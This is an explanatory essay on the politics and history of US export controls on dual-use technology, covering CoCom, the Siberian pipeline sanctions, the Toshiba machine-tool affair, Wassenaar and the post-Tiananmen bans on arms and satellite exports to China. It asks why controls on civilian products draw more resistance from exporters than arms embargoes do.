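# Export controls on dual-use technology and AI: why controls on civilian products meet more resistance than arms embargoes

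## What export controls are and who pays for them

Export controls are rules that forbid sending particular goods, software or know-how abroad, or that require a government licence first. An arms embargo is narrower and bans selling weapons and other military items to a named country or group. In the United States, arms embargoes seldom meet organised domestic opposition, but controls on computers, satellites, encryption software and chips do. Governments have alternately tightened and loosened these controls since the early Cold War.

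The modern American system began in 1940, when Congress let the president control exports of military equipment. The controls expanded to civilian goods two years later. The Export Control Act of 1949 continued these powers in peacetime to protect domestic supply, foreign policy and national security. That same year, the United States and its allies set up CoCom, the committee that coordinated the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc. Civilian goods stayed under control because they could strengthen an adversary's industry and so, indirectly, its armed forces (The Foreign Service Journal, 2025). It is not obvious which civilian goods this reasoning would exclude. According to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2021), Congress let the main statute lapse in 1994, and apart from one ten-month renewal, presidents used emergency powers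 to keep the rules in force until 2018.

### Two lists, two departments

An export licence is permission for a particular transaction. The firm tells the government what it wants to send, to whom and for what use, and officials approve the transaction, refuse it or attach conditions. If a company shows controlled know-how to a foreign engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to that engineer's country, even though nothing has crossed a border. An individual who commits a criminal violation can be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years.

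The State Department keeps the munitions list of military items under rules known as ITAR. The Commerce Department keeps the Commerce list under the Export Administration Regulations, and it mostly covers dual-use items, meaning products, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. Civilian products can contain more advanced technology than weapons do. *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* (Bradford, Li and Waxman, 2025) points out that a new iPhone may contain three-nanometre chips, while the latest American stealth fighter still uses ninety-nanometre ones, a generation about twenty years old. Controls on the most advanced chips therefore affect consumer and business products first.

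The two departments run quite different systems, as the Congressional Research Service described them in 2021:

| | State Department | Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a licence | The item itself, for nearly every destination | The item, the country, the buyer and the use |
| Time limit | None in general before 2008; then 60 days, with six exceptions | Other agencies answer within 30 days; disputes among them end within 90, unless one reaches the president |
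| Notice to Congress | 15 or 30 days before large sales | None for ordinary dual-use sales |
| Registration | Yearly fee for every manufacturer, exporting or not | None |
| Foreign products with American parts | One listed part of any value brings the product under control | For most items, only above 25% controlled American content |

The last row probably matters most to a firm with commercial customers. A European manufacturer that builds a single munitions-list component into its product needs the State Department's authorisation to transfer that product, even to another NATO country. A purchasing manager who has been through this once has good reason to look for a part elsewhere.

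The Defense, State and Energy Departments may review licence applications to the Commerce Department, and a department that disagrees with a decision can appeal up to the president. But an agency that misses its 30-day deadline is treated as having no objection, and Commerce grants exceptions that allow whole classes of goods to be exported without a licence. When the Obama administration moved less sensitive military parts from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce list, total applications to the two departments fell from 104,133 in 2010 to 71,294 in 2018.

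Much of a control's cost depends on those exceptions. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, cites an estimate that $22.6 billion of American exports to China in 2020, about 18% of the total, involved controlled dual-use technology. Nearly 98% of that trade went without a licence. Exporters may mind a long control list with generous exceptions less than a short one with none.

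### Whether a control can work

The exporters' oldest argument is foreign availability, meaning that the buyer can get a comparable product from a supplier outside the control. Congress has told officials to consider foreign availability since 1969, and the regulations set a demanding test: the foreign item must be of comparable quality, actually available to the country concerned, and plentiful enough to make the American control ineffective. A firm that meets the test can sometimes get a license refusal overturned.

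The word "comparable" has caused trouble from the start and still does. At a House hearing in 1969, companies complained that officials would use any American lead in quality as grounds to refuse a sale, even though that lead was why the customer had come to them. If they waited for competitors to catch up, they argued, the market would be gone. Both sides had a point, since higher quality makes a product more valuable to both the exporter and the adversary.

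Controllability is whether a government can in practice keep an item from a determined buyer. It depends on how many firms make the item, how many copies are already in circulation and how easily someone can carry or duplicate it. A government can control a huge machine made in a single factory, but it can hardly control a program that anyone can copy, even if every copy began in one country. *Beyond "Fortress America"*, a National Academies report on American science and security, states that unilateral restrictions work only where the United States is "the sole supplier, or where it has overwhelming market dominance" (quoted in PRI's *Technology*, 2009).

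Allies can supply the dominance that one country lacks, so CSET's *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence* recommends acting with them rather than abruptly and alone. But *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) observes that joint control regimes tend to grow, and that a longer list is harder to enforce and gives members more reason to defect.

### Concentrated costs, spread benefits

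Some controls provoke a fight and others do not, and one explanation starts with the economist Mancur Olson. He argued in 1965 that small groups with much at stake organise more easily than large groups with little. Each member of a large group can leave the work to the others, and most do. Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, applies this to business, arguing that firms with large stakes in a rule often get their way because voters have little incentive even to learn what is being proposed.

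The political scientist James Q. Wilson turned this into a scheme of four kinds of politics, according to whether a policy's costs and benefits fall on a few or on many. In the grid in Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, a policy with concentrated costs and dispersed benefits produces "entrepreneurial politics". A new export control fits this type. Someone, perhaps a legislator or a campaigner, has to give the scattered beneficiaries political weight, which is far easier after a scandal or a sudden threat. Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, stresses that Wilson was classifying policy changes. Loosening a control reverses the distribution, so the gains go to a few exporters and the added risk to everybody. Wilson called that "client politics", and it usually goes on quietly. If the scheme holds, controls should arrive after an alarming event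 and weaken between events.

Suppose a technology company has revenue of $10 billion a year, 5% of it from countries that a new export control closes off. The company loses $500 million in annual sales and, at a 20% profit margin, $100 million in annual profit. A serious lobbying campaign against the control might cost $5 million. On average, the campaign would recover its cost within a year if it raised the chance of repeal by five percentage points. If repeal would restore the sales for five years, an increase of one point would be enough.

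Suppose the control saves the United States $1 billion a year in defence spending. That is twice the lost sales and ten times the lost profit, but divided among roughly 340 million people it comes to about $3 each, and few people would write to Congress over that amount. The benefit is also much harder to see than the loss, which the firm can find in its order book. According to The Foreign Service Journal, a 1986 CIA report estimated that the Soviet semiconductor industry was eight to nine years behind the American one, but judged that export controls were only "possibly" a factor.

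The argument so far also applies to arms makers. They are few, large and practised at lobbying, so by Olson's logic alone they would fight every embargo. But unlike a civilian technology firm, an arms maker sells mainly to its own government, which also decides on its export licences and, under the Foreign Military Sales programme, often makes the foreign sale itself. If an arms maker had the same hypothetical revenue of $10 billion, with $8 billion of it from the Pentagon, an embargo that took away $50 million in sales would reduce its profit by $10 million. The same $5 million campaign would have to raise the chance of repeal by fifty points to pay for itself in a year. It would also annoy the customer that provides most of the firm's revenue, a risk that a civilian firm dependent on foreign sales does not face.

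The explanation is plausible but easy to overstate. Wilson himself thought the theory that industries simply capture their regulators was misguided, so he sent students into government agencies to test it, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*. Firms may organise and still lose. Lobbying is also not the only influence on policy. Bradford and colleagues accept that threats and power drive the contest over chips, and they argue that domestic commercial pressure restrains it.

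### Control Hawks and the Run Faster coalition

The two sides also argue about more than money. In *Trading with the Enemy*, Meijer (2016) used 199 interviews, declassified documents and leaked diplomatic cables to trace how the US has controlled technology exports to China since 1979. He found that the "Control Hawks" of the 1990s wanted to deny China technology, while the rival "Run Faster" coalition wanted to stay ahead by selling it and reinvesting the proceeds. According to Alter's (2025) review, *U.S. Export Controls Across Time*, Meijer places the hawks mainly in Congress, with sympathisers at think tanks and among the Pentagon's career staff and former officials. Businesses pushed in the same direction as Run Faster, mostly for their own economic reasons.

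Both camps cared about the gap between American capabilities and an adversary's. A 1999 speech from BXA, the Commerce bureau that then handled export licences, described two ways to widen it, slowing the adversary down or advancing faster. But a control may slow both countries. If it sets the adversary back by *d* years and, through lost sales and research, sets the United States back by *s* years, the gap widens only if *d* is larger than *s*. The strategist Thomas Schelling's 1958 definition of export controls already allowed for this by counting any loss of one's own military strength as a disadvantage.

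Run Faster officials thought that *d* was often close to zero. As Kot sets out their case, if American firms could not sell to China, foreign firms would, and China would get the technology anyway. Meanwhile *s* was growing, because the American military had come to rely on commercial industry. Phenomenal World, reviewing a history of export controls by Mario Daniels and John Krige, describes the expected cycle, in which firms would win world markets and put the profits into research, and the armed forces would buy the results. On this view, if a control drives away chipmakers' customers, the Pentagon eventually loses its lead. Some of the Pentagon's own advisers were sympathetic, and in December 1999 the Defense Science Board (1999) backed a task force that wanted the department to modernise its export rules.

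The hawks' best argument is that a licence for a civilian customer is safe only if the goods stay with that customer. An outside government cannot check this where the state can direct private firms and the army shares its suppliers with civilian industry. Kot calls this a problem of "distinguishability" and shows that Run Faster could present looser controls as good for security only if the exports did not directly help the Chinese military. A sale is also hard to undo. The Bucy Report of 1976, a study led by a Texas Instruments executive for the Pentagon, warned that the transfer of know-how mattered more than the risk of a buyer reverse-engineering a finished product.

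A control does not have to stop every sale to be useful. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that closing the right chokepoints delays China's military and raises its costs, which buys time for the United States and its allies. Hawks proposed diplomacy to deal with foreign availability, the problem that buyers can get the same goods from other countries. Wortzel (2000), in *Export Controls and National Security*, wanted allies to agree on what the threats were before Washington sped up its licensing. In August 2026, signatories of a letter to House leaders still argued for denial, calling it "dangerous and shortsighted" to let adversaries buy advanced chips and the tools to make them. The Foundation for American Innovation published the letter as *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026).

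The dispute depends on whether the buyer has another source and whether lost sales reduce research, and both vary by product. The link between sales and research is less certain than Run Faster suggested. Phenomenal World's reviewer objects that American firms built their supply chains in Asia mainly to find cheap labour, not to fund research. Alter argues that Meijer's portrait of the pro-trade camp makes anyone who disagrees with the hawks seem to put profit before security. Many advocates of trade in the 1960s and 1970s sincerely thought it was the better security policy.

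Run Faster gave exporters a national security argument of their own and allies inside the government who believed it, which may matter more for the politics of controls than whether the exporters were sincere. The same argument is hard to make for selling missiles to an adversary. Trade then strengthened its supporters. Meijer found that loosening controls for strategic reasons in the 1980s created "vested interests" in American industry, which went on to press for even looser rules.

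### Five questions for each case

Complaining about export controls is constant and takes little effort, so complaints are a poor measure of resistance. Resistance can be compared across decades only if outsiders can observe it, as they can with lobbying, bills to weaken a control, waivers, an ally's refusal to join, and repeal. Smuggling is evasion rather than resistance, because a smuggler has no interest in changing the law and may even profit from it.

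Five questions make the cases comparable, from CoCom to AI models.

1. Who buys the product? If the explanation is right, resistance grows with the share of sales that goes to civilian customers abroad.
2. Who organised? A few large losers should manage it sooner than many small ones, and a standing coalition such as the one computer makers built in the 1990s should outlast any single dispute.
3. What was available elsewhere? A foreign supplier strengthens the exporters' case, and an ally who declines to join a control may be protecting that supplier.
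4. What event changed the politics? A massacre, a spying scandal or a technical surprise can make a scattered benefit vivid for a while.
5. What was the outcome? The control may have survived, shrunk under waivers and higher thresholds (the technical levels above which a product needs a licence), or disappeared.

Only the answer to the fifth question could count against the theory. It would do so if arms makers fought embargoes as hard as chipmakers fight licensing rules, or if firms with large foreign sales did not oppose a costly control. Satellite makers are already a difficult case for the theory, because Congress moved their products to the munitions list in 1998 even though they had commercial customers around the world.

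## The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, 1949 to 1994

CoCom's member governments controlled both weapons and civilian goods, and for the same buyers. Comparing CoCom's lists shows that the civilian controls met more resistance than the arms embargo.

### How CoCom worked

The United States began requiring licences for exports to Europe in March 1948 and then asked its allies to do the same. Early in 1949 Britain and France drew up a joint list, much shorter than the American one. By the end of that year several governments were meeting in Paris as the Consultative Group, which set general policy, according to the US Department of Commerce's *The Consultative Group* (1955). The group's working committee, CoCom, first met in February 1950, sat permanently in Paris and did the detailed bargaining. By 1955 the fifteen members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland.

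No treaty created CoCom, and until 1952 its members tried to keep its existence secret. The US Department of Defense's *Economic Defense Policy Review* (1955) gives two reasons. Members would have had to register a formal agreement with the United Nations, and publicity would have caused political trouble for some of them at home. Few voters in member countries would have objected to a ban on selling tanks to Stalin, so the trouble would presumably have come from the restrictions on other goods.

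Decisions had to be unanimous, so any one government could block adding an item to the lists or removing one. The power to block removals suited Washington whenever the others wanted looser controls. American officials approached governments one at a time and tried to isolate the last objector. Pentagon staff still complained that agreement usually came at the "lowest common denominator", and they blamed exporters. Firms lobbied their trade ministries, which pressed the foreign ministries and the delegates in Paris.

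For several years, aid gave Washington strong leverage over reluctant governments. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to cut off American economic assistance to any country that would not help control strategic exports to the Soviet Union (Wallerstein and Snyder, 1991, *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*).

CoCom kept separate lists for arms and atomic energy items, and members embargoed everything on both. It divided industrial goods into three lists: goods under embargo, goods that members could sell in limited quantities, and a watch list of goods whose sales they only monitored. Another list covered goods that members would sell to the Soviet Union but not to China. A government that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask the committee for an exception.

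### The cut of 1954

The arms and atomic lists caused little argument. President Truman said in June 1951 that the United States and Western Europe had barred such shipments to the Soviet bloc long before the Korean War (Truman Library, 1951). The industrial lists were more contentious. By 1954 European factories had recovered, American aid was falling, and governments wanted customers in the East.

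Britain led the push for a shorter embargo list. Its trade minister, Peter Thorneycroft, argued in Parliament that a shorter list with tighter enforcement would work better than a long one (Hansard, 1954). In early July he settled the outlines of a deal in Washington with Harold Stassen, who ran the American foreign aid agency. Britain would get its shorter lists, and in return it would police deals in which British traders sold embargoed goods located abroad. Other members would stop such goods from passing through their ports to the bloc. The two governments also secretly agreed to use Britain's lack of controls on such deals as leverage to make the other members act first, according to the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in France* (1954).

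The new lists took effect on 16 August 1954. American officials counted about 260 embargoed industrial items before the cut and British ministers about 250.

| CoCom list | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial goods under embargo | about 250 to 260 items | about 170 |
| Industrial goods under quantity limits | about 90 | about 20 |
| Industrial goods on the watch list | about 100 | about 60 |
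| Arms | full embargo | full embargo; a uniform list from April 1955 |
| Atomic energy items | full embargo | full embargo; a separate list from July 1954 |

The US Department of Commerce recorded no change in controls on arms and atomic items during this review. If anything, those controls became firmer. Until then members had used a "reference" list of munitions, and the CIA's *List of Export Control Lists* (1956) dates the binding international versions to the months around and after the cut. An American estimate of the effects of a sweeping relaxation, published in the State Department's historical records, still assumed a complete embargo on arms and atomic equipment.

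Item counts are a crude measure. Asked whether a one-third cut in items meant a one-third cut in value, Thorneycroft told Parliament that the two were hard to compare, partly because officials had also redefined many of the remaining items. The same exchange in Hansard suggests who wanted the cut. Harold Wilson, the future prime minister, asked about machine tools and warned that British shipyards were losing orders. Another member spoke for the Glasgow locomotive industry, where employers and workers feared unemployment, but nobody spoke for arms makers. Ships were so contentious that the two governments had been haggling over whether the bloc could buy 150,000 or 200,000 tons of merchant vessels, and whether the top speed should be 15 knots or 16.

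American companies had much less to lose. The Commerce study put American exports to the bloc and China at $693.5 million in 1947, a small part of the country's trade. By 1954 exports to Eastern Europe were down to $6 million and those to China had practically ended, which left American firms with little business there to defend. The State Department has published the record of a National Security Council meeting in the spring of 1954 at which Eisenhower favoured being "pretty generous" to the British. Robert Anderson, a senior defence official, predicted that a much shorter allied control list would bring American businessmen to Washington asking for the same.

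### Economic warfare and strategic embargo

Political scientist Michael Mastanduno's distinction between economic warfare and a strategic embargo helps explain these quarrels. Economic warfare tries to weaken the adversary's whole economy, on the theory that a poorer country can afford less military power, while a strategic embargo denies only items that would add directly and significantly to the adversary's forces.

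Steel rolling mills illustrate the difference because they make sheet metal for cars as readily as for tanks. Under economic warfare they belong on the list because steel is basic to industry, while under a strategic embargo somebody has to show a particular military use. Apart from ships, rolling mills were the only disputed item that Stassen and Thorneycroft could not settle in July 1954. They postponed the decision until December and asked their intelligence services to investigate.

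The United States wanted to wage extensive economic warfare, but its allies went along only briefly, while they depended on American aid and the Korean War made the danger seem immediate. By 1955, Commerce Department staff could report that the allies would control goods of direct military importance, but that most would not control goods that merely supported Soviet industry.

Part of the reason was economic. Some European countries bought grain, timber and coal from the bloc and needed to sell goods there to pay for them. The same study describes allies' resentment that Washington asked them to give up Eastern customers while its tariffs and "Buy American" rules kept their goods out of the American market. Denmark complained strongly about this in July 1954. Beliefs also differed, since Churchill and others thought trade would reduce tension. Industrial exporters benefited from this belief,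 but that does not show that they originated it.

The United States never gave up the broader aim. It kept its own controls on many items that CoCom had released, and in 1962 Congress amended the law to cover exports that added to an adversary's "economic potential" as well as its military strength. The allies' narrower version worked best. *Hard Then, Harder Now* credits CoCom with reasonable success in the 1960s, when the members had settled on a narrow strategic embargo.

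### Britain drops the China differential

During the Korean War the allies had agreed to treat China more strictly than the Soviet Union, and diplomats called the gap the "China differential". The 1954 cut applied only to the Soviet bloc in Europe, so it greatly widened the gap. A British firm could now sell many goods to Moscow that it could not sell to Peking, and nothing prevented those goods from being sent on to China. The CIA found that more than 100,000 tons of controlled Western goods reached China through the bloc's European ports in 1954. The embargo delayed these goods and made them more expensive, but did not keep them out.

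Governments first got round the differential by stretching the exceptions procedure. Kalijarvi (1957), in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs*, reports that members presented embargoed goods worth $3 million as exceptions in 1954, $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million in 1956. Exceptions on that scale greatly weakened the control without any vote to repeal it.

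Members split openly in May 1957. The CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957) traces the pressure to end the differential largely to commercial interests in Britain, Japan, France and West Germany. On 7 May France proposed ending it within a year, and the United States offered to free many items if members tightened control of the rest. By 23 May a majority, including the United States, had accepted a compromise, but Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected it.

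On 30 May the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Parliament that Britain would use the same lists for China as for the Soviet bloc. Items under embargo for both would stay under embargo (Hansard, 1957). Lloyd expected most other members to follow, and they did. The unanimity rule allowed any member to block a new policy, but the committee had no way to make a member keep applying the old one.

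The sums at stake were modest. The CIA estimated that bringing the China controls down to the CoCom level would save China about $35 million a year in transport costs and premium prices, or about 9% of its recorded imports from non-communist countries in 1956. British exporters gained less than they had hoped. The following year Secretary of State John Foster Dulles remarked that Britain's trade with China was still small and that the British would now have to blame the Chinese for it, according to a National Security Council record. Eisenhower then called much of the control system "damned silly".

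Lloyd was by then asking for further relaxation of the controls. In another National Security Council record, from early 1958, Dulles reported that Lloyd wanted the West to keep controls on clearly military items but thought anything like an economic blockade was out of date. Dulles was inclined to agree. *Time*'s "Cutting the List" reported that CoCom cut its embargo list again that year, from 181 items to 118, and ended all quantity limits.

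### The Siberian pipeline, 1982

During the détente of the 1970s, requests for exceptions ran into the thousands each year, and Western governments lent the East money to buy their goods. The allies' stake in this trade grew much faster than Washington's influence over them. *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, put official export credits to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe in 1977 at about $7 billion from West Germany and France, nearly $5 billion from Japan, and $945 million from the United States.

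The biggest joint project was a pipeline to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. Washington disliked it because it would make Europe dependent on Soviet gas. When Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, the Reagan administration punished Moscow by banning American exports of oil and gas drilling equipment and pipelaying machinery. This was an American foreign policy control, not a CoCom one, so European companies were free to fill the orders.

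In June 1982 Washington closed that gap by extending the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to independent European firms that used American components or manufactured under an American licence. A European manufacturer could therefore break American law by carrying out a contract that was legal in its own country and signed before the ban existed.

Britain and France responded with blocking laws, which forbid companies on their territory to obey another country's trade ban, and European governments told their firms to honour the contracts. The French government ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, an American equipment maker, to ship its compressors despite Washington's ban, and Dresser sued the US government. Margaret Thatcher, one of Reagan's closest allies, said that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend" and pointed to the jobs it was losing.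 The ban was harder to defend because the administration had already lifted Carter's grain embargo under political pressure, so American farmers could sell to the Soviet Union while European engineering firms could not.

Reagan withdrew the pipeline sanctions in November 1982. He presented the withdrawal as part of an allied understanding to study East-West trade and credit together and strengthen controls on strategic goods, but France denied being party to any agreement. The pipeline went ahead. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the embargo left the Soviet Union practically unaffected.

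The consequences in the West lasted longer. Wallerstein and Snyder report that other CoCom members became generally suspicious of American motives and could not, or would not, continue to separate American foreign policy from CoCom's common purposes. No other member afterwards agreed to require permission for re-exports or to carry out intrusive checks on how buyers used dual-use goods. Foreign manufacturers began to redesign their products to avoid American parts. American exporters who had been unable to deliver on signed contracts won permanent protection in the 1985 export law, which shielded existing contracts from new foreign policy controls.

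### Three lessons for controls on China

In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from this history and argue that American controls on Chinese technology will disappoint their supporters.

1. Controls spread, which makes them harder to enforce. Officials start with a few military technologies and then find that civilian industry supports the army, that a ban is a convenient way to punish bad behaviour, and that no politician wants to look soft. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that were on sale all over the world.
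2. Determined buyers get the goods. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB officers worldwide were working to steal technology. The Soviet Union still fell behind because its factories could not absorb or spread what the spies brought home. Managers had production quotas to meet, and a new process put the quota at risk. Chinese firms face competition and have shown in solar panels and batteries that they can absorb foreign technology and then improve on it.
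3. Partners quarrel, and they have more to quarrel about now. Trade with the Warsaw Pact was never more than a tenth of the CoCom countries' total trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding critical minerals.

They conclude that Washington should keep its list short and not try to build a new CoCom, because a formal organisation would force countries to choose sides and some might decline.

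The third lesson is hard to dispute after 1957 and 1982. The first needs more qualification than they give it. CoCom's embargo list fell by more than half between early 1954 and 1958. A later annual review covered about 120 items, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, and there were still only 116 categories in 1990. These counts fit a cycle better than steady growth, though they don't show that the controls stayed narrow, because one category can cover many products and the American list was always longer. Controls expanded after Korea and Afghanistan and contracted when fear faded and exporters regained their influence.

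### What CoCom achieved

The second lesson is that a control's success depends on its purpose. CoCom failed if it was meant to keep technology out of the Soviet bloc forever. It did better by the more modest standard OTA described in 1979, under which controls work if they delay the other side or make the technology difficult and costly to acquire. The economist Philip Hanson, whose study of Soviet technology imports Lind and Mastanduno themselves call authoritative, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years.

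The evidence of Soviet theft also supports both sides. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained, openly or covertly, some 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. The figure reflects badly on the people guarding the technology. But it also suggests that the Soviets were getting much less of it through ordinary purchases, as one would expect if the embargo was working. Stolen equipment tends to arrive later than purchased equipment, in smaller numbers and without the supplier's engineers.

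Nobody has measured well how long the embargo delayed Soviet technology. The Pentagon calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years to between 4 and 6 by the mid-1980s, while the CIA estimated in 1986 that the lead in semiconductors was still 8 to 9 years. Neither estimate separates the effect of export controls from that of central planning.

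The best-known violation came to light in 1987. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, had sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could move a cutting tool along nine axes. A Leningrad shipyard used them to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had turned the Soviet buyers down before, but changed its mind when it learned that French firms were selling similar machines in breach of the rules. The French government argued in its defence that the French machines were only "slightly above" the CoCom limit and that CoCom did not work very well anyway.

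The milling machine sale is better evidence that controls matter than any estimate of lead time. The Soviet navy needed the machines, had trouble getting them while suppliers obeyed the rules, and put them to military use once suppliers broke the rules. The harm to NATO is much less certain. American intelligence found the new propellers, and NATO had more difficulty tracking the submarines, but the fleet became quieter for several reasons, and how much the machines contributed is unknown. The sale also weakens the argument for leaving civilian machinery uncontrolled, because machine tools are the kind of dual-use item that European exporters had fought to free from controls since 1954.

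The Toshiba affair's political effect in Washington is easier to establish. Two months before the news broke, a National Academies panel had published the strongest evidence so far for the exporters' case. American firms had needed individual licences for about $62 billion of dual-use exports in 1985, some 40% of all manufactured exports, and a consultant to the panel estimated that the controls cost the American economy around $9.3 billion. Congress had been moving towards looser rules. After the news broke, members of Congress smashed Toshiba products with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn in front of television cameras. According to Wallerstein and Snyder, the affair ended any serious prospect of looser controls under Reagan. The threat of submarines that NATO could not hear gave the public a concrete reason to support controls, and for a while this outweighed concern about their economic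 cost.

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

After the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, Western European firms wanted to sell there, and the old argument about controls on computers, machine tools and telecommunications resumed. Talks in February 1990 stalled, largely because of American resistance, but later that year the members agreed to remove 38 of the 116 categories, as Tech Monitor reported. CoCom lost its target when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and its members disbanded it in 1994. By then, American computer makers were already fighting over the speed thresholds in US export rules.

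Washington wanted the embargo's successor to keep some of the old restrictions on exports to Russia. A British official's memo, published online as *Pages 5-8 from FCO 177-1357* (2023), describes a confidential State Department list of highly sensitive items that were to be withheld from Russia and other destinations under a side agreement. The official doubted whether the nuclear items belonged on the list, since other agreements already covered them.

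The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996, was much weaker. It names no target country. Its 42 members include Russia, but China has never joined. Members share a control list covering conventional weapons and dual-use goods and tell one another about some of their exports, but each decides for itself whether to approve a sale, and no member can veto another's. Russia has used its seat to obstruct updates to the list, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. The most advanced machines for printing chips are on the list, but no member has to refuse to sell them to China, so Washington has had to bargain directly with the Dutch and Japanese governments.

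## The sanctions on China after Tiananmen: a lasting arms ban and a waived satellite ban

On 4 June 1989 Chinese troops killed pro-democracy demonstrators in and around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. President George H. W. Bush responded by suspending arms sales to China and exports of American satellites for launch on Chinese rockets. In February 1990 Congress wrote both bans into one law. The bans had the same target, cause and test for a waiver, so they come closer to a controlled comparison than anything in CoCom's history. The arms ban has lasted ever since, but presidents had waived the satellite ban 13 times by early 1998.

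### One law, one test

In section 902 of the Foreign Relations Authorization Act for 1990 and 1991, the U.S. Congress suspended seven kinds of dealings with China. It stopped export licences for everything on the munitions list, including helicopters and their parts, and for police equipment, which the act calls crime control and detection instruments. It also banned exports of American satellites for launch on Chinese-owned rockets. It froze nuclear cooperation, government insurance for American investors and trade promotion money, and told the president to oppose loosening CoCom controls on China.

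A president could lift the bans on arms and satellites by sending Congress either of two reports. The first had to show progress on political reform throughout China, including Tibet, and cover martial law, executions of peaceful dissidents, political prisoners, human rights and the jamming of Voice of America broadcasts. The alternative was a report that lifting the ban was "in the national interest", a phrase that Congress did not define. The section did not require a vote. Nuclear exports needed further assurances, but the test was the same for missiles and communications satellites.

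Every satellite waiver was granted on national-interest grounds. When Bush waived the ban for six projects at once in September 1992, his message to Congress was one paragraph with a justification attached (White House, 1992).

Congress also exempted munitions-list parts designed for civil products, such as navigation gear for airliners, from the arms ban unless the president found that the buyer was the Chinese military or security forces. Aircraft makers therefore had less reason to oppose the ban.

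The two bans overlapped at first because communications satellites were on the munitions list in 1990, so exporting one could require waivers of both. It is therefore more useful to compare satellites with weapons than to compare the two bans.

### Thirteen waivers for satellites, one for weapons

Kan's *China* (2003), a chronology for the Congressional Research Service, lists 13 satellite waivers covering 20 projects. Bush signed three, for nine projects, and Clinton signed ten, for eleven. The first came on 19 December 1989, six months after the killings and two months before section 902 became law. The U.S. House Select Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC* also lists 13 waivers. GAO's *China* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors, counts 11 waivers for 21 projects, starting from 1990.

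Weapons got one waiver over the same years, in December 1992, when Bush let the Pentagon close out four government-to-government programmes that the sanctions had frozen. China received two modified F-8 fighter fuselages with avionics kits, four anti-submarine torpedoes, two artillery-locating radars and some components for a shell factory. Bush told Congress that the deliveries would not add significantly to China's military capability, and that closing out the programmes might win Chinese cooperation against weapons proliferation. The United States supplied the goods without support and opened no new programmes.

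| | Weapons | Satellites launched in China |
|---|---|---|
| First waiver | December 1992 | December 1989 |
| Waivers, 1989 to 1998 | 1, to finish four old programmes | 13, for 20 projects |
| Value | $36.3 million | $237 million in State Department licences |
| Buyers | Chinese government | Operators in China, Hong Kong, Australia, Sweden, the Philippines and elsewhere |

The satellite figure is rough. It leaves out the many projects that the Commerce Department licensed, but it counts what firms applied to export, which is often more than they shipped. Encryption equipment, then on the munitions list, is hard to assign to one column. Presidents waived the ban for about $63 million of this equipment, mostly for civil uses or satellites, though GAO also found a $4.3 million communications export to China's air force.

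Later waivers for munitions-list items were just as narrow, and none reopened the sale of weapons to the Chinese army. According to the Congressional Research Service, George W. Bush allowed a bomb disposal unit for the Shanghai fire department, equipment to clean up chemical weapons that Japan had left in China, and sensors for Boeing airliners. Obama permitted temporary exports of C-130 cargo aircraft to respond to oil spills at sea.

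The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2016) records that nearly all the Tiananmen sanctions had lapsed or been waived by 2016. Those on munitions, police equipment and government investment insurance remained. The satellite ban also remained in law, and the waivers for it had stopped in 1998, when a scandal over failed launches led Congress to return satellites to the munitions list.

### Who asked for waivers

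American firms had little existing business to lose in either arms or satellites. The arms trade consisted mainly of the four programmes, which Washington had agreed to between 1985 and 1987. The satellite trade had barely begun. The Space Review's *A short history of export control policy* dates it to 1988, when President Reagan signed a deal allowing China nine launches of American-built satellites through 1994. China did not launch its first foreign satellite until April 1990. Past sales therefore cannot explain why the satellite ban was waived while the arms ban lasted.

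Expected sales explain more of the difference between the two bans. American launch pads were overbooked, Chinese rockets were cheap, and satellite operators around the world wanted to use them. A ban on Chinese launches could therefore prevent an American manufacturer from selling a satellite to an Australian or Swedish customer. Kan lists China itself as the user in only six of the 20 projects that received waivers, though several others belonged to Hong Kong companies with Chinese state investors. Chinese demand also grew. In 1997 China agreed to pay Loral, an American manufacturer, $200 million for one satellite, more than five times the value of all the military equipment that Bush had released.

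The best-documented lobbying was against separate sanctions, which Clinton imposed on Chinese firms in August 1993 for missile-related sales to Pakistan. These sanctions also blocked satellites. That autumn C. Michael Armstrong, the chairman of Hughes, had two satellite deals at stake. He told Clinton personally that sanctions would force 5,000 layoffs and send China to European suppliers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Flap Could Hurt High-Tech Exporters*. The newspaper credits industry with a key role in changing the president's mind. Lobbying was not the only reason, since Clinton lifted the missile sanctions in November 1994 after China had promised not to export such missiles. But he had already signed another Tiananmen waiver that July, while China's launch company was still under the missile sanctions.

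The exporters also had Republican allies in Congress. Newt Gingrich, later Speaker of the House, had Lockheed Martin factories in his Georgia district. Bob Dole, who led the Senate Republicans, listened to Boeing and Raytheon, which had plants in Kansas.

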